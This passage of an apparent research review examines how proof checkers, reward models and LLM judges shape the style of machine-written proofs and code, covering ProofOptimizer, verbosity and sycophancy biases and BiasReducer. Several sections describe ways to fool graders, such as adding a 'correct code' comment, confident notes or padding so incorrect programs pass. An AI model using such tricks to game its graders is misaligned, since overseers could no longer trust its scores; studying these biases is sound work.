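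Reputation can't fully explain the judge's choices. On 1,418 papers posted after its release, the judge still did better than chance at identifying the results that authors chose to state in their introductions. It had more difficulty distinguishing 1,467 selected results from duller variants written by a language model, such as special cases and weaker versions. Excluding trivial variants, it ranked the real result first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random guessing. This test is closer to elegance than the others, because the variants express much the same idea as the original and mathematicians preferred the original's way of expressing it.

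All the judges in these two studies had further training after pretraining, so human text alone may not explain why they agree or disagree with people.

### A preference for familiar text

People's tastes influence a model again when developers collect comparisons between outputs. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the people who label these comparisons have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to favour text that sounds familiar. The paper measures familiarity by the probability that a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, gives to a text.

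Zhang and colleagues' main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59% of the time, and an answer one standard deviation less typical won about 41%, a difference of 17 to 19 percentage points depending on the base model. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These datasets are weaker evidence because a language model supplied the labels in one of them and most had no separate correctness rating to hold fixed.

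The effect seems real, but calling it a bias assumes that familiarity doesn't make an answer better. Clear sentences are usually more probable than garbled ones, and readers aren't wrong to find them more helpful. The study could also have missed a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judge easily processed text as more truthful. If familiar wording led raters to mark wrong answers as correct, matching the pairs on those same ratings would hide the errors.

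Zhang and colleagues also calculate how the bias would affect training. They treat a rater's score as the answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The optimal trained model then produces equally good answers with probabilities proportional to p^γ, where p is the base model's probability and γ = 1 + α/β. Suppose the base model writes the induction for the odd-number theorem twice as often as the picture, and people consider the two equally good. If γ is 3, the trained model writes the induction eight times as often. The value of γ is uncertain because the estimates of α (0.57 and 0.65) come from average probabilities per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

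In this example, the bias favours the textbook proof over the more surprising one. People value surprise as part of elegance, so a preference for familiar text could make a model's proofs smoother but less elegant.

### Writing in a style without judging by it

A model can write polished proofs simply because polished text usually comes next, without comparing versions and choosing the more elegant one. If so, its writing and its judgments could change separately. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that the two did change separately for short stories. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through training on example answers and then on ranked pairs of answers. At each stage, the model wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

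Stories from later in training were more predictable, as measured by a base model from the other family. Surprise per word fragment fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Almost all of this drop came from training on example answers, before any training on preferences, which suggests that imitation mattered more here than typicality bias in preference labels. But when asked which story was better, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable one, by the best estimate, though the data can't rule out a shift of about 3 points on an average pair.

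Unlike the base models, the trained judges did not reliably prefer a story to the same words in random order when asked which was more *creative*. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Before asking a model which of two proofs is more elegant, a researcher should check that it can make that kind of judgment.

These were small models writing fiction, and larger models' mathematical writing may match their judgments more closely. But the result shows that a model can write in a style without having a matching criterion. Training on finished proofs is enough to explain why a model writes the odd-number induction in tidy textbook form. It would not easily explain why a model that can tell the spot check from a proof offers the spot check anyway, because mathematicians who know the difference seldom publish the spot check as a proof.

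## Training with a proof checker and a reward for shortness

Reinforcement learning can change the style a model picked up from human text, but only where style affects the reward. When Lean grades the output, a ten-line proof and a thousand-line proof of the same theorem earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor the shorter one.

### Proofs that only have to pass

Models trained this way, usually called provers, write proofs that are correct but bloated. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) criticize these proofs for redundant steps and for using powerful automation where a simple step would do. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad ran to 4,357 lines and had 16 times as many characters as the informal version. Some of that length is unavoidable, because a formal proof has to spell out steps that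 a human reader would fill in.

A small example shows the waste more clearly. The task is to prove that if x is a negative whole number and 24x leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 1199, then x is at most −449. Goedel-Prover-V2, another prover, restated the assumptions under new names and then checked every value from −448 to −1. Lean's built-in `omega` command, which solves many problems about whole numbers automatically, proves the theorem in one step. Goedel-Prover-V2 used `omega` inside its long proof but never found the one-step proof in 64 attempts.

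Padding may even help a prover. When it's unclear which of three commands will finish a step, the prover can include all three for Lean to try. This sometimes makes the proof succeed, and a grader that doesn't score length doesn't penalize the extra commands, so it could still encourage long proofs.

People would prefer the short proof, but the prover's criterion is misaligned only if the prover passes over a short proof it could have written, and 64 failed attempts suggest that it couldn't have written this one.

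### Rewarding shorter proofs

Gu and colleagues built ProofOptimizer, a system that takes a valid Lean proof and looks for a shorter one. They measure length in tokens, roughly the words and symbols of the proof. The count ignores comments and line breaks, and a long name counts the same as a short one. The model therefore can't lower the count by deleting comments or shortening names, two of the easiest ways to exploit a measure of length.

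Nobody had a large collection of long proofs paired with short ones, so the researchers made their own training data. They broke solutions to existing problems into 518,000 small theorems and threw out those that Lean's automation could prove immediately. Goedel-Prover then proved 145,000 of the remaining 307,000.

The first part of ProofOptimizer is a *linter*, an ordinary program that deletes commands that have no effect on the proof. Gu and colleagues tested it on 194 Goedel-Prover proofs from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems, and 75 from PutnamBench, a benchmark based on a harder competition for undergraduates. The linter alone reduced the average length from 334 tokens to 302 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 1,359 on PutnamBench.

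The second part is a language model with 7 billion parameters, which learns by *expert iteration*. It writes four new versions of each proof, and Lean discards the invalid ones. The shortest valid version becomes a training example if it has at least 20% fewer tokens than the original, a threshold meant to teach the model substantial simplifications instead of small trims. The model trains on these examples, and the next round starts from the shortened proofs.

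Gu and colleagues also trained a version with reinforcement learning, after two rounds of expert iteration. If x is the original proof, y is the new one and |x| and |y| are their lengths, the reward is

R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|

when y is valid and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints the numerator as |y| − |x|, which would punish every improvement and must be a slip.) Cutting a 200-token proof to a valid 50 tokens earns 0.75. An invalid 20-token proof earns nothing, and neither does an unchanged copy.

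The model earns no reward for a broken proof, but this doesn't make it cautious. Suppose a safe edit removes 20% of a proof and works 90% of the time, while a bold edit removes 60% and works 40% of the time. Their expected rewards are 0.18 and 0.24, so training favours the bold edit even though it usually breaks the proof. This does no harm as long as Lean catches the failures and the original proof is kept, but it would matter a great deal if the grader accepted some broken proofs.

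Reinforcement learning made the model better at shortening a proof in a single try, but its attempts became less varied. On miniF2F it removed 63.6% of the linted proof on average, compared with 49.0% for the model trained only by expert iteration. When each model had 32 tries and kept the best, expert iteration was slightly ahead, at 72.3% to 70.9%. The reversal was larger on PutnamBench, where the model trained with reinforcement learning removed 14.9% to the other's 8.2% with one try, but 21.1% to its 26.3% with 32. If people value surprise in a proof, this loss of variety is a drawback, because varied attempts are more likely to include a surprising proof.

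Repeated shortening with the expert-iteration model gave the best results. In each round, the model wrote 64 versions of a proof, and the shortest valid one became the starting point for the next round. After six such rounds and two more with 1,024 versions each, the average length had fallen from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench. One PutnamBench proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76. Longer proofs were harder to shorten, mainly because the model had trouble keeping them correct.

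The researchers also asked Goedel-Prover, which had learned to make proofs pass, to repair the shortened proofs that Lean had rejected. It did so by putting back unnecessary steps, and many of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. On miniF2F, only 4.8% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best proof ProofOptimizer had already found, even after the linter had cleaned them up.

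ProofOptimizer shortened Seed-Prover's four published olympiad proofs by 44% to 54% when given far more computing time, about 3,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor per problem. The proof of the first problem fell from 36,478 tokens to 20,506, so at least 44% of it was unnecessary. ProofOptimizer kept the statement of every intermediate theorem and shortened only the proofs, so the overall plan of each solution stayed the same.

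Short proofs also seem to be slightly better training data. Gu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same problems, one with Goedel-Prover's proofs (147 tokens on average) and one with shortened versions (85 tokens). The second copy did about 2% better on miniF2F. The experiment was preliminary and the effect small, but it gives developers a reason to reward shortness even if they don't care about elegance.

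### When the shorter proof is worse

Most of the shortened proofs were also faster for Lean to check. On miniF2F, 114 of the 194 became more than 10% faster. A few became much slower, and one of these is an example of what proof length doesn't measure.

The problem is to prove that m + n is at least 72, where m and n are positive whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. Both Lean proofs begin with the fact that mn = 8 × 112 = 896. The next step in both is to assume that m + n is less than 72, so m and n are each at most 71.

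The original proof goes through the 71 possible values of m and runs `omega` on each. Once m is fixed, `omega` can usually prove that no suitable n exists, because m doesn't divide 896 or because the matching n is too large. The proof goes through the values of n only for the two remaining cases, m = 28 and m = 32. The shortened proof leaves out `omega` and tries every m with every n, up to 71 × 71 = 5,041 pairs. It has fewer tokens but takes 74.6 seconds to check, up from 4.9.

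A person could avoid the search. Since 8 is the greatest common divisor, m = 8a and n = 8b, where a and b have no common factor. The least common multiple is then 8ab, so ab = 14. The numbers a and b must be 1 and 14 or 2 and 7, so their sum is at least 9 and m + n is at least 72. Most mathematicians would probably call this the elegant proof. ProofOptimizer's version is short because it leaves the search to the computer.

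Another shortened proof has only two commands. The problem is to find the sum of the even-numbered terms in a sequence where each term is one more than the last and the first 98 terms add up to 137. A human solver can pair each even-numbered term with the one before it. The 49 even-numbered terms total 49 more than the other 49, so they add up to (137 + 49) / 2 = 93. The two commands instead make Lean write out the sums term by term and solve the resulting equations, which takes 10.8 seconds, compared with 0.9 for the original proof.

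In both cases the model preferred the shorter proof to one that library maintainers would have good reason to keep. This criterion is misaligned, but only mildly, since Lean guarantees that the proof is valid either way.

Gu and colleagues fixed this fault by changing the measure. They repeated the shortening with the same model but kept the candidate with the fewest *heartbeats*, Lean's unit for counting computation steps, instead of the fewest tokens. The short but slow proofs disappeared from miniF2F, and the number of proofs that became more than 10% faster rose from 114 to 138. The proofs were still much shorter than the originals, averaging 96 tokens, because length and computation usually fall together. The researchers did not retrain the model, so the experiment shows only that heartbeats are a better basis for choosing between candidates. It does not show what a model would learn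 if it were rewarded for reducing them.

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, later timed ProofOptimizer's published miniF2F proofs and found that they were 12.9% slower on average in relative terms, even though they saved about a second per proof. Both can be true because a short proof can slow down by a large percentage while adding little time. For example, if one proof goes from 1 second to 5 and another from 20 seconds to 10, the total time falls by 6 seconds, but the average relative change is a 175% increase. Their own system uses a general-purpose language model and a library of 9,237 rewriting strategies. Its average relative checking time on miniF2F doubled when it chose strategies without regard to speed, but fell by 30% when it favoured strategies that had made earlier proofs faster to check.

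### What reviewers ask of a proof

Lean users also shorten proofs by hand, which they call *golfing* after code golf, the game of solving a programming task in the fewest characters. Xu (2025) welcomed the system in *ProofOptimizer*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, writing "Finally we have a golfing model". Human golfers, however, have rules about when to stop shortening a proof.

The published values of Lean's library Mathlib include "Proof golfing, but not overgolfing". According to them, a better proof sometimes has fewer characters or lines but often has more, and reducing the count is not a goal. Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide*, which advises reviewers of proposed changes, permits golfing as long as the proof stays readable, and applies this condition less strictly to trivial results. That leniency seems sensible, since few people read the proof of a trivial result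 to learn from it.

Reviewers also often ask contributors to break a theorem into many small lemmas, which are named intermediate results. They want comments that sketch the argument of a long proof, and they try to keep out code that is slow to check. A token count doesn't measure comments or speed, and it can penalise a new lemma because its statement and proof add tokens. Reviewers also spend much of their effort on whether definitions are right and theorems are general enough, but a system that rewrites only proofs can't change definitions or theorem statements.

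Maintainers also promise to keep accepted code working as Lean changes. Shorter proofs may make this easier because they have fewer commands that an update could break. Lu and colleagues took miniF2F proofs that worked in one version of Lean and tried them in a version ten releases later. Of 194 originals, 140 still worked, compared with 161 of the versions shortened by ProofOptimizer and 166 of those shortened by Lean Refactor. But on PutnamBench the originals held up better than either set of shortened proofs, so shortening doesn't always help.

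Machine-written proofs make these norms harder to uphold because reviewers have little time, which *MathlibPR* describes as the bottleneck on the library's growth. In *sloplib*, another forum discussion, Buzzard (2026) has the impression that most maintainers are "kind of horrified" at the idea of AI writing Mathlib, and he expects current tools to produce proofs ten times longer than necessary. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman discusses a proposal to send such proofs to a separate library called "merely true". The name also fits Lean's feedback to a prover, which covers only whether a proof is correct.

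### Looking for a better measure

Researchers had tried to optimise proofs for more than length before ProofOptimizer. ImProver (2024) prompted GPT-4o to rewrite Lean proofs for any goal that a program could measure. Its successor, *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026), trains a small model separately for each of three goals: fewer commands, fewer named results from outside the proof, and more independent subproofs ("modularity"). Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues say that these measures are proxies and that they did not check them against maintainers' preferences.

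The last two measures could reward changes that don't improve a proof. One of their examples is a one-line proof that one system of logic is no stronger than another. It cites the lemma that this holds whenever the first system's axioms are among the second's, and uses automation to check the axioms. The version optimised for modularity restates the lemma as a subproof, checks the axioms in another subproof, and combines the two. It scores higher and is several times longer, but a reader learns almost nothing new from it. Replacing a named lemma with an automatic command lowers the count of named results, even though the command uses many results without naming them.

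After two rounds of training for fewer named results, the share of problems on which the model made a real improvement had risen from 3.7% to 10.6%, but the share of its rewrites that compiled had fallen from 75% to 46%. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to larger edits, which bring greater gains but fail more often. Compilation did not fall in the same way when they trained for shortness, so the trade-off depends on the training goal.

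The system also found little to shorten in Mathlib. The best of 16 attempts removed an average of 0.016 commands per proof there, compared with 1.283 in a physics library. A reward for shortness therefore helps most with padded machine proofs and very little with proofs that careful people have already shortened.

Another approach is to combine several measures, so that a large loss on one counts against a gain on another. Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition, scores a proof by averaging three percentages: the reduction in length, the reduction in heartbeats, and the share of required Lean versions in which the proof works. Suppose two rewrites work in every version. One cuts the length by half but needs 50% more heartbeats, so it scores (50 − 50 + 100) / 3 = 33.3, the same as an unchanged proof. The other cuts the length by only a quarter but halves the heartbeats, so it scores 58.3.

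Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, describe the entry that won the competition's track for openly available models. They tell the model that a longer proof can score better if it saves enough computation. The final proofs averaged 82.18 and worked in every required version, so the reductions in length and heartbeats averaged about 73%. The combined score would penalize the 5,041-pair search, but it doesn't measure whether a person can follow the proof.

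In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have models follow the steps people use to tidy a proof, rather than optimize a single target. The models pick out pieces of the argument that might be useful elsewhere, restate them as general lemmas, prove the lemmas and rewrite the original proof to use them.

The main example is a Putnam problem about compact sets of rational numbers. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The problem is to prove that for any list K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rationals, some compact set of rationals doesn't fit inside any Kₙ. For each n, let qₙ be a rational outside Kₙ, chosen so that the qₙ converge to 0. The set of 0 and all the qₙ is compact, but it doesn't fit inside any Kₙ, because it contains qₙ.

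The original machine proof buries this idea in a long argument, from first principles, that the new set is compact. An ordinary coding agent asked to tidy the proof moved that argument into a lemma about this one set, which only shortened the proof from 86 lines to 84. Proof-Refactor instead found two general facts: any non-empty open set of rationals contains a point outside a given compact set, and a sequence converges if its terms approach a point at a certain rate. With these, the proof could use an existing Mathlib result to show that the set is compact, and it came to 52 lines. Nobody had rewarded the system for shortness, so the shortening was a side effect of a better proof, as Mathlib's values describe.

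The wider results are less clear. On 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, Proof-Refactor scored higher than the ordinary agent for quality (4.27 against 3.96) but removed fewer words (4.5% against 8.3%). On 96 older problems, it did better on both measures. But in another comparison on a smaller set, it lost on 52% of the problems and won on only 39%, so a minority of large gains must have raised its average. An LLM judge gave the quality scores, using criteria such as readability and reuse. When people reviewed 28 of the problems with the same criteria, the judge agreed with them about which version was better 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

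## How graders come to reward style

Lean can't measure whether a proof is readable, so developers who want to reward clarity, insight or elegance need a grader that has learned from people's choices, usually a reward model or an LLM judge. Such a grader can learn to reward a stylistic feature even if those people never cared about it.

### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score r. Training fits these scores to people's choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

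P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This formula is equivalent to the one that turned mathematicians' choices between proofs into numbers. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing, so any feature that helps predict their choices can gain weight.

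Suppose people always choose the more complete of two answers and don't care about length. In 70% of pairs, the more complete answer is also the longer one. The reward model can only estimate completeness, and its estimate picks out the more complete answer in 80% of pairs, whatever their lengths. To best predict people's choices, the model must score an answer ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher for seeming more complete and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher for being longer. If someone pads an answer without adding content, the padded version scores 0.85 higher than the original, and the model predicts that people will choose it 70% of the time, even though they would have no reason to prefer it.

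Giving weight to length makes sense on the training data, where length was evidence of completeness. It becomes an error when something changes an answer's length but not its completeness. A grader that could measure completeness perfectly would give length no weight, so graders rely most on proxies when the quality itself is hard to measure.

Suppose people choose the more elegant of two proofs, the more elegant proof is shorter in 70% of pairs, and the model correctly identifies it in only 60%. The reward for shortness is still ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, but the reward for apparent elegance is only ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the shorter proof gets the higher reward whenever the two conflict.

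### Where people and graders differ

Length was the first proxy of this kind to attract much attention. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reviews findings from 2023 and 2024 on this *verbosity bias*. Reward models scored longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help, and GPT-4, when used as a judge, tended to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality. A likely source was the preference data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are overrepresented among the ones people chose.

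In ordinary data, however, a longer answer may also be a better one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared only the two rewritten versions, so that both carried any traces of rewriting. In one example, the version with jargon says that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of saying that it helps to maintain healthy blood pressure. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

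In one test, four reward models favored length, jargon and vagueness more than people did. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They also chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs.

With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The agreement doesn't settle whether the preference is good. Someone who likes a numbered list at first glance might, on reflection, prefer connected prose for an argument whose steps depend on one another.

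The reward models favoured the sycophantic version no more than people did, but three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that human raters systematically reward sycophantic answers in ordinary preference data.

The human votes in the experiment were noisy. On length, the reported level of agreement implies that all three voters agreed on only about one pair in six, which is less often than three coin tosses would all match. This noise inflates the disagreement between graders and people on individual pairs, which averaged 39.4%. But it should also pull the overall rate at which people chose the longer version towards 50%, so it doesn't explain why that rate was only a third.

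Bharadwaj and colleagues then searched 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data for the source of the biases. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, but they chose it only 20.9% of the time when jargon was the main difference. Presumably jargon often accompanies expertise, which people value, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. This explanation works less well for length, because length was related to people's choices in about the same way in the training data as in the experiment.

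To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other one. With 500 to 1,000 of these *counterfactual* pairs per feature, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. The changes for length, lists and sycophancy were all within the margin of error. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers have a plausible explanation for the increases. The models had favored lists about as much as people did, and agreeable answers somewhat less, so training them against both moved them away from people's preferences.

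This kind of overshooting is easy because the answer with the feature is always the worse one in the new pairs. A model that lowers scores for the feature therefore fits those pairs at least as well as a model that gives it no weight.

### When a correction becomes a new bias

Developers of newer reward models have selected their training data to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding the correct answer should not change how often a grader with no length bias scores it above the wrong one. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher, before and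 after a repair that Fein and colleagues propose.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer padded | Correct answer padded, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five graders, has the classic verbosity bias. It scored 83.7% but did no better than chance when the two answers were about equally long, so it was mostly rewarding length. The other four favor concise answers. AllenAI's model, for example, preferred the wrong answer 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% of the time when the correct one was padded.

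The small language model that padded the answers may have introduced mistakes, which would justify some of the penalty, but they don't seem to be the main explanation. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over padded answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replaced each answer's activation h with h − (p·h)p before the model computed its score. Removing this direction recovered most of the loss for three of the four newer models, and scattered mistakes would probably not all lie along one direction. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

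The same kind of repair worked for tone. All five models penalised uncertainty. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced how often it beat a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A grader like this could mark down a proof for including an honest note that one step needs checking.

The repair did not work for sycophancy. Reward models that could identify the right answer on their own still scored a user's wrong suggestion higher in 24% to 63% of cases, and the repair couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend slightly on how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models, a bias similar to the typicality bias in human raters. They expect this to be hard to repair simply, too.

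An overcorrection for length is especially hard to notice in a grader meant to reward elegance, because it looks like good taste. Readers soon complain about needless jargon, but many admire brevity. A grader that simply preferred shorter proofs might agree with mathematicians on many pairs of valid proofs, so its developers would have little reason to suspect it. The fault would appear only when the shorter candidate was wrong, as when the spot check of the odd-number theorem is graded against the proof by induction.

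The right amount of correction is also unclear. A grader should ignore brevity when one answer to an arithmetic problem is correct and the other is wrong. It should probably give brevity some weight when comparing two valid proofs, since the mathematicians in Sa and colleagues' study tended to prefer shorter equations. Nobody has measured how much weight, and the answer may depend on whether the reader is a beginner or an expert.

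### Style in verdicts on proofs and code

A correctness filter would prevent the worst of this, but only if style didn't affect its results. Lean can provide such a filter for formal proofs. For proofs in ordinary language and programs without good tests, developers often use an LLM judge, which may have its own style biases.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) tested whether judges of university-level proofs reward dense mathematical notation. Scores from two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, rose slightly with the density of the formatting code used for symbols and equations (correlations of 0.169 and 0.157), while the correlation for GPT-5.2 Pro was statistically indistinguishable from zero (−0.036). Even the larger correlations each account for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and they are weak evidence of bias because the denser proofs may have differed in other ways. *Beyond Benchmarks*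 (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which a model rewrites a proof in an assigned style but must keep its mathematics the same, including any errors, so that a change in the grade would be due to the style.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran a test of this kind on programs. They collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, and removed all the comments. They then made changes that don't affect what a program does and asked six LLM judges whether each program was correct. All six changed some of their verdicts.

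The bluntest change was adding the comment "correct code". Llama 3.1 70B had accepted 49% of the correct Python programs and 17% of the incorrect ones, and with the comment it accepted 83% and 42%. A comment that misdescribed the task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 87% to 60%. People might reasonably object to a misleading comment too, because it would confuse whoever maintains the code, but the judges' task was to decide whether the program worked.

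Other changes made the code uglier but made judges more likely to accept it. When Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names in Python programs with random strings of 24 letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 84% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and 48% of the incorrect ones, up from 37%. Random two-letter names also raised acceptance, but single-letter names lowered it. Adding eight unused functions raised acceptance to 89% of correct programs and 53% of incorrect ones. Adding just one had no consistent effect across judges and languages.

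Few programmers would call random names and unused functions elegant. Moon and colleagues didn't test people, but they cite research suggesting that such names make code harder to understand. People probably don't share the judge's bias toward such code. Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict helped only partly. Gemini still accepted more incorrect programs with random names (38%) than with the original names (30%), and it rejected more correct programs than it had without writing test cases.

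If a judge like this were used to filter out incorrect programs, they would pass more often because of their style. A later step that selects the most elegant program could then pick an incorrect one, even if it judged elegance perfectly.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) changed only the judge's instructions, not the code. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect program, and the instructions could include a note about each. On code-generation problems without notes, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program 61% of the time when it was correct and 56% when it was wrong, so it was a poor judge even without them. When the notes gave the first program a "confident, constructive tone" and the second a hesitant one, it chose the first 93% of the time when it was correct and 92% when it was wrong. Calling the first program a refined revision of the second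 had a similar but smaller effect (87% and 83%).

The judge also favored programs described as concise. When the notes called the first program extended and highly detailed and the second concise, the judge chose the first only 30% of the time when the first was correct and 28% when it was wrong. The choices of Qwen3-4B, a somewhat better judge, shifted in the same directions but by less. A GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between software tests also fell, from 77% to 63%, when a note described the first answer as having rich formatting and engaging trivia.

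A judge has some reason to prefer a program described as a revision "edited for clarity and correctness", so not all of this is style bias. People respond to such notes too, as pure mathematicians did to the mention of *Proofs from THE BOOK*. A confident tone is a much worse reason to prefer a program, since it has little to do with whether the code works.

The two code studies' findings on length also seem to conflict. Moon and colleagues' judge became more lenient as unused code made the programs longer, while Zhao and colleagues' judges were harsher on programs that a note described as long. The judges and tasks were different, but both results could hold for the same grader. If so, a model could earn a high score by padding its code and describing it as concise.

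### Editing the reward model

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to correct several biases in a grader without retraining it. The paper applies it to reward models that compute a score as w·h + b, where h is the model's internal representation of an answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The method changes only w and covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

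For each attribute, Liu and colleagues estimate the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. They then replace w with

w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

where λ is the strength of the edit. At λ = 1 the score no longer changes when h moves along C. Smaller values weaken the dependence and larger ones reverse it. For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without costing more than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Given a new set of answers, the method ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and applies up to four edits. It does this without information about which answers people preferred.

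BiasReducer raised the average accuracy of five open reward models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on three tests in which style can mislead a grader. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. BiasReducer also beat two methods based on further training in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and test.

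The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues built the test from real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting, so a grader that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. A higher score could therefore mean that a model has stopped rewarding length or that it has started penalizing it, as Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but a better test would include pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

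The method needs access to a reward model's weights, so developers can't apply it to an LLM judge they can only query. It also needs a sample of the new answers in advance, though 100 were enough to reproduce its choice of attribute in 89% of trials. After editing, the reward models were still wrong on about a quarter to a half of the pairs, depending on the test.

The method can reduce a grader's reliance on a proxy for elegance, but its main limit is that it can't supply a better measure of elegance. The grader in the earlier example combined an estimate of elegance that was right 60% of the time with shortness, which was right 70% of the time. It followed shortness whenever the two disagreed, so it agreed with people on 70% of pairs. Removing shortness would leave only the elegance estimate and lower agreement to 60%. BiasReducer's two-point limit would block that edit before any pair's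 ranking changed.

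## How training passes a grader's bias to the model

A grader's bias can change how a model writes even if it is too small to notice in any one verdict, because training applies the bias to a huge number of outputs. The simplest example is *best-of-n selection*, in which a model writes n outputs and the grader keeps the one with the highest score.

### How a slight bias adds up

Suppose a grader's score is an output's quality plus half its style, where "style" is some feature that shouldn't count. Quality and style are independent across the model's outputs, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Given two outputs, this grader picks the higher-quality one 85% of the time, so it seems fairly reliable.

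Now the grader scores 16 outputs and keeps the best. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12, so the winning score averages about 1.97. Quality accounts for 1 of the 1.25 units of variance, or 80%, so it contributes 1.58 of the 1.97. The other 0.39 comes from style. Because style has half the weight of quality in the score, the winner's style averages 0.79 standard deviations above the mean.

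An unbiased grader would have picked winners with an average quality of 1.77, so the bias removes about a tenth of the gain from selection. The change in style is easier to see, because the average winner has more of the style the grader favors than about 79% of the model's ordinary outputs, while a reader who sees only winners can't tell that slightly better outputs were available.

Style matters more when the outputs are about equally good. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.2 instead of 1, the winner's style rises to 1.64, close to the 1.77 it would reach if the grader judged only style. A strong model that nearly always writes good proofs would therefore pick up more of its grader's taste than a weak one.

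Selection changes the model itself when the selected outputs become training data, as in the expert iteration that Gu and colleagues used to shorten proofs. If the next round's outputs centre on those selected in the last round and vary as much as before, style rises by another 0.79 each round. In practice the outputs usually become less varied, which slows the rise.

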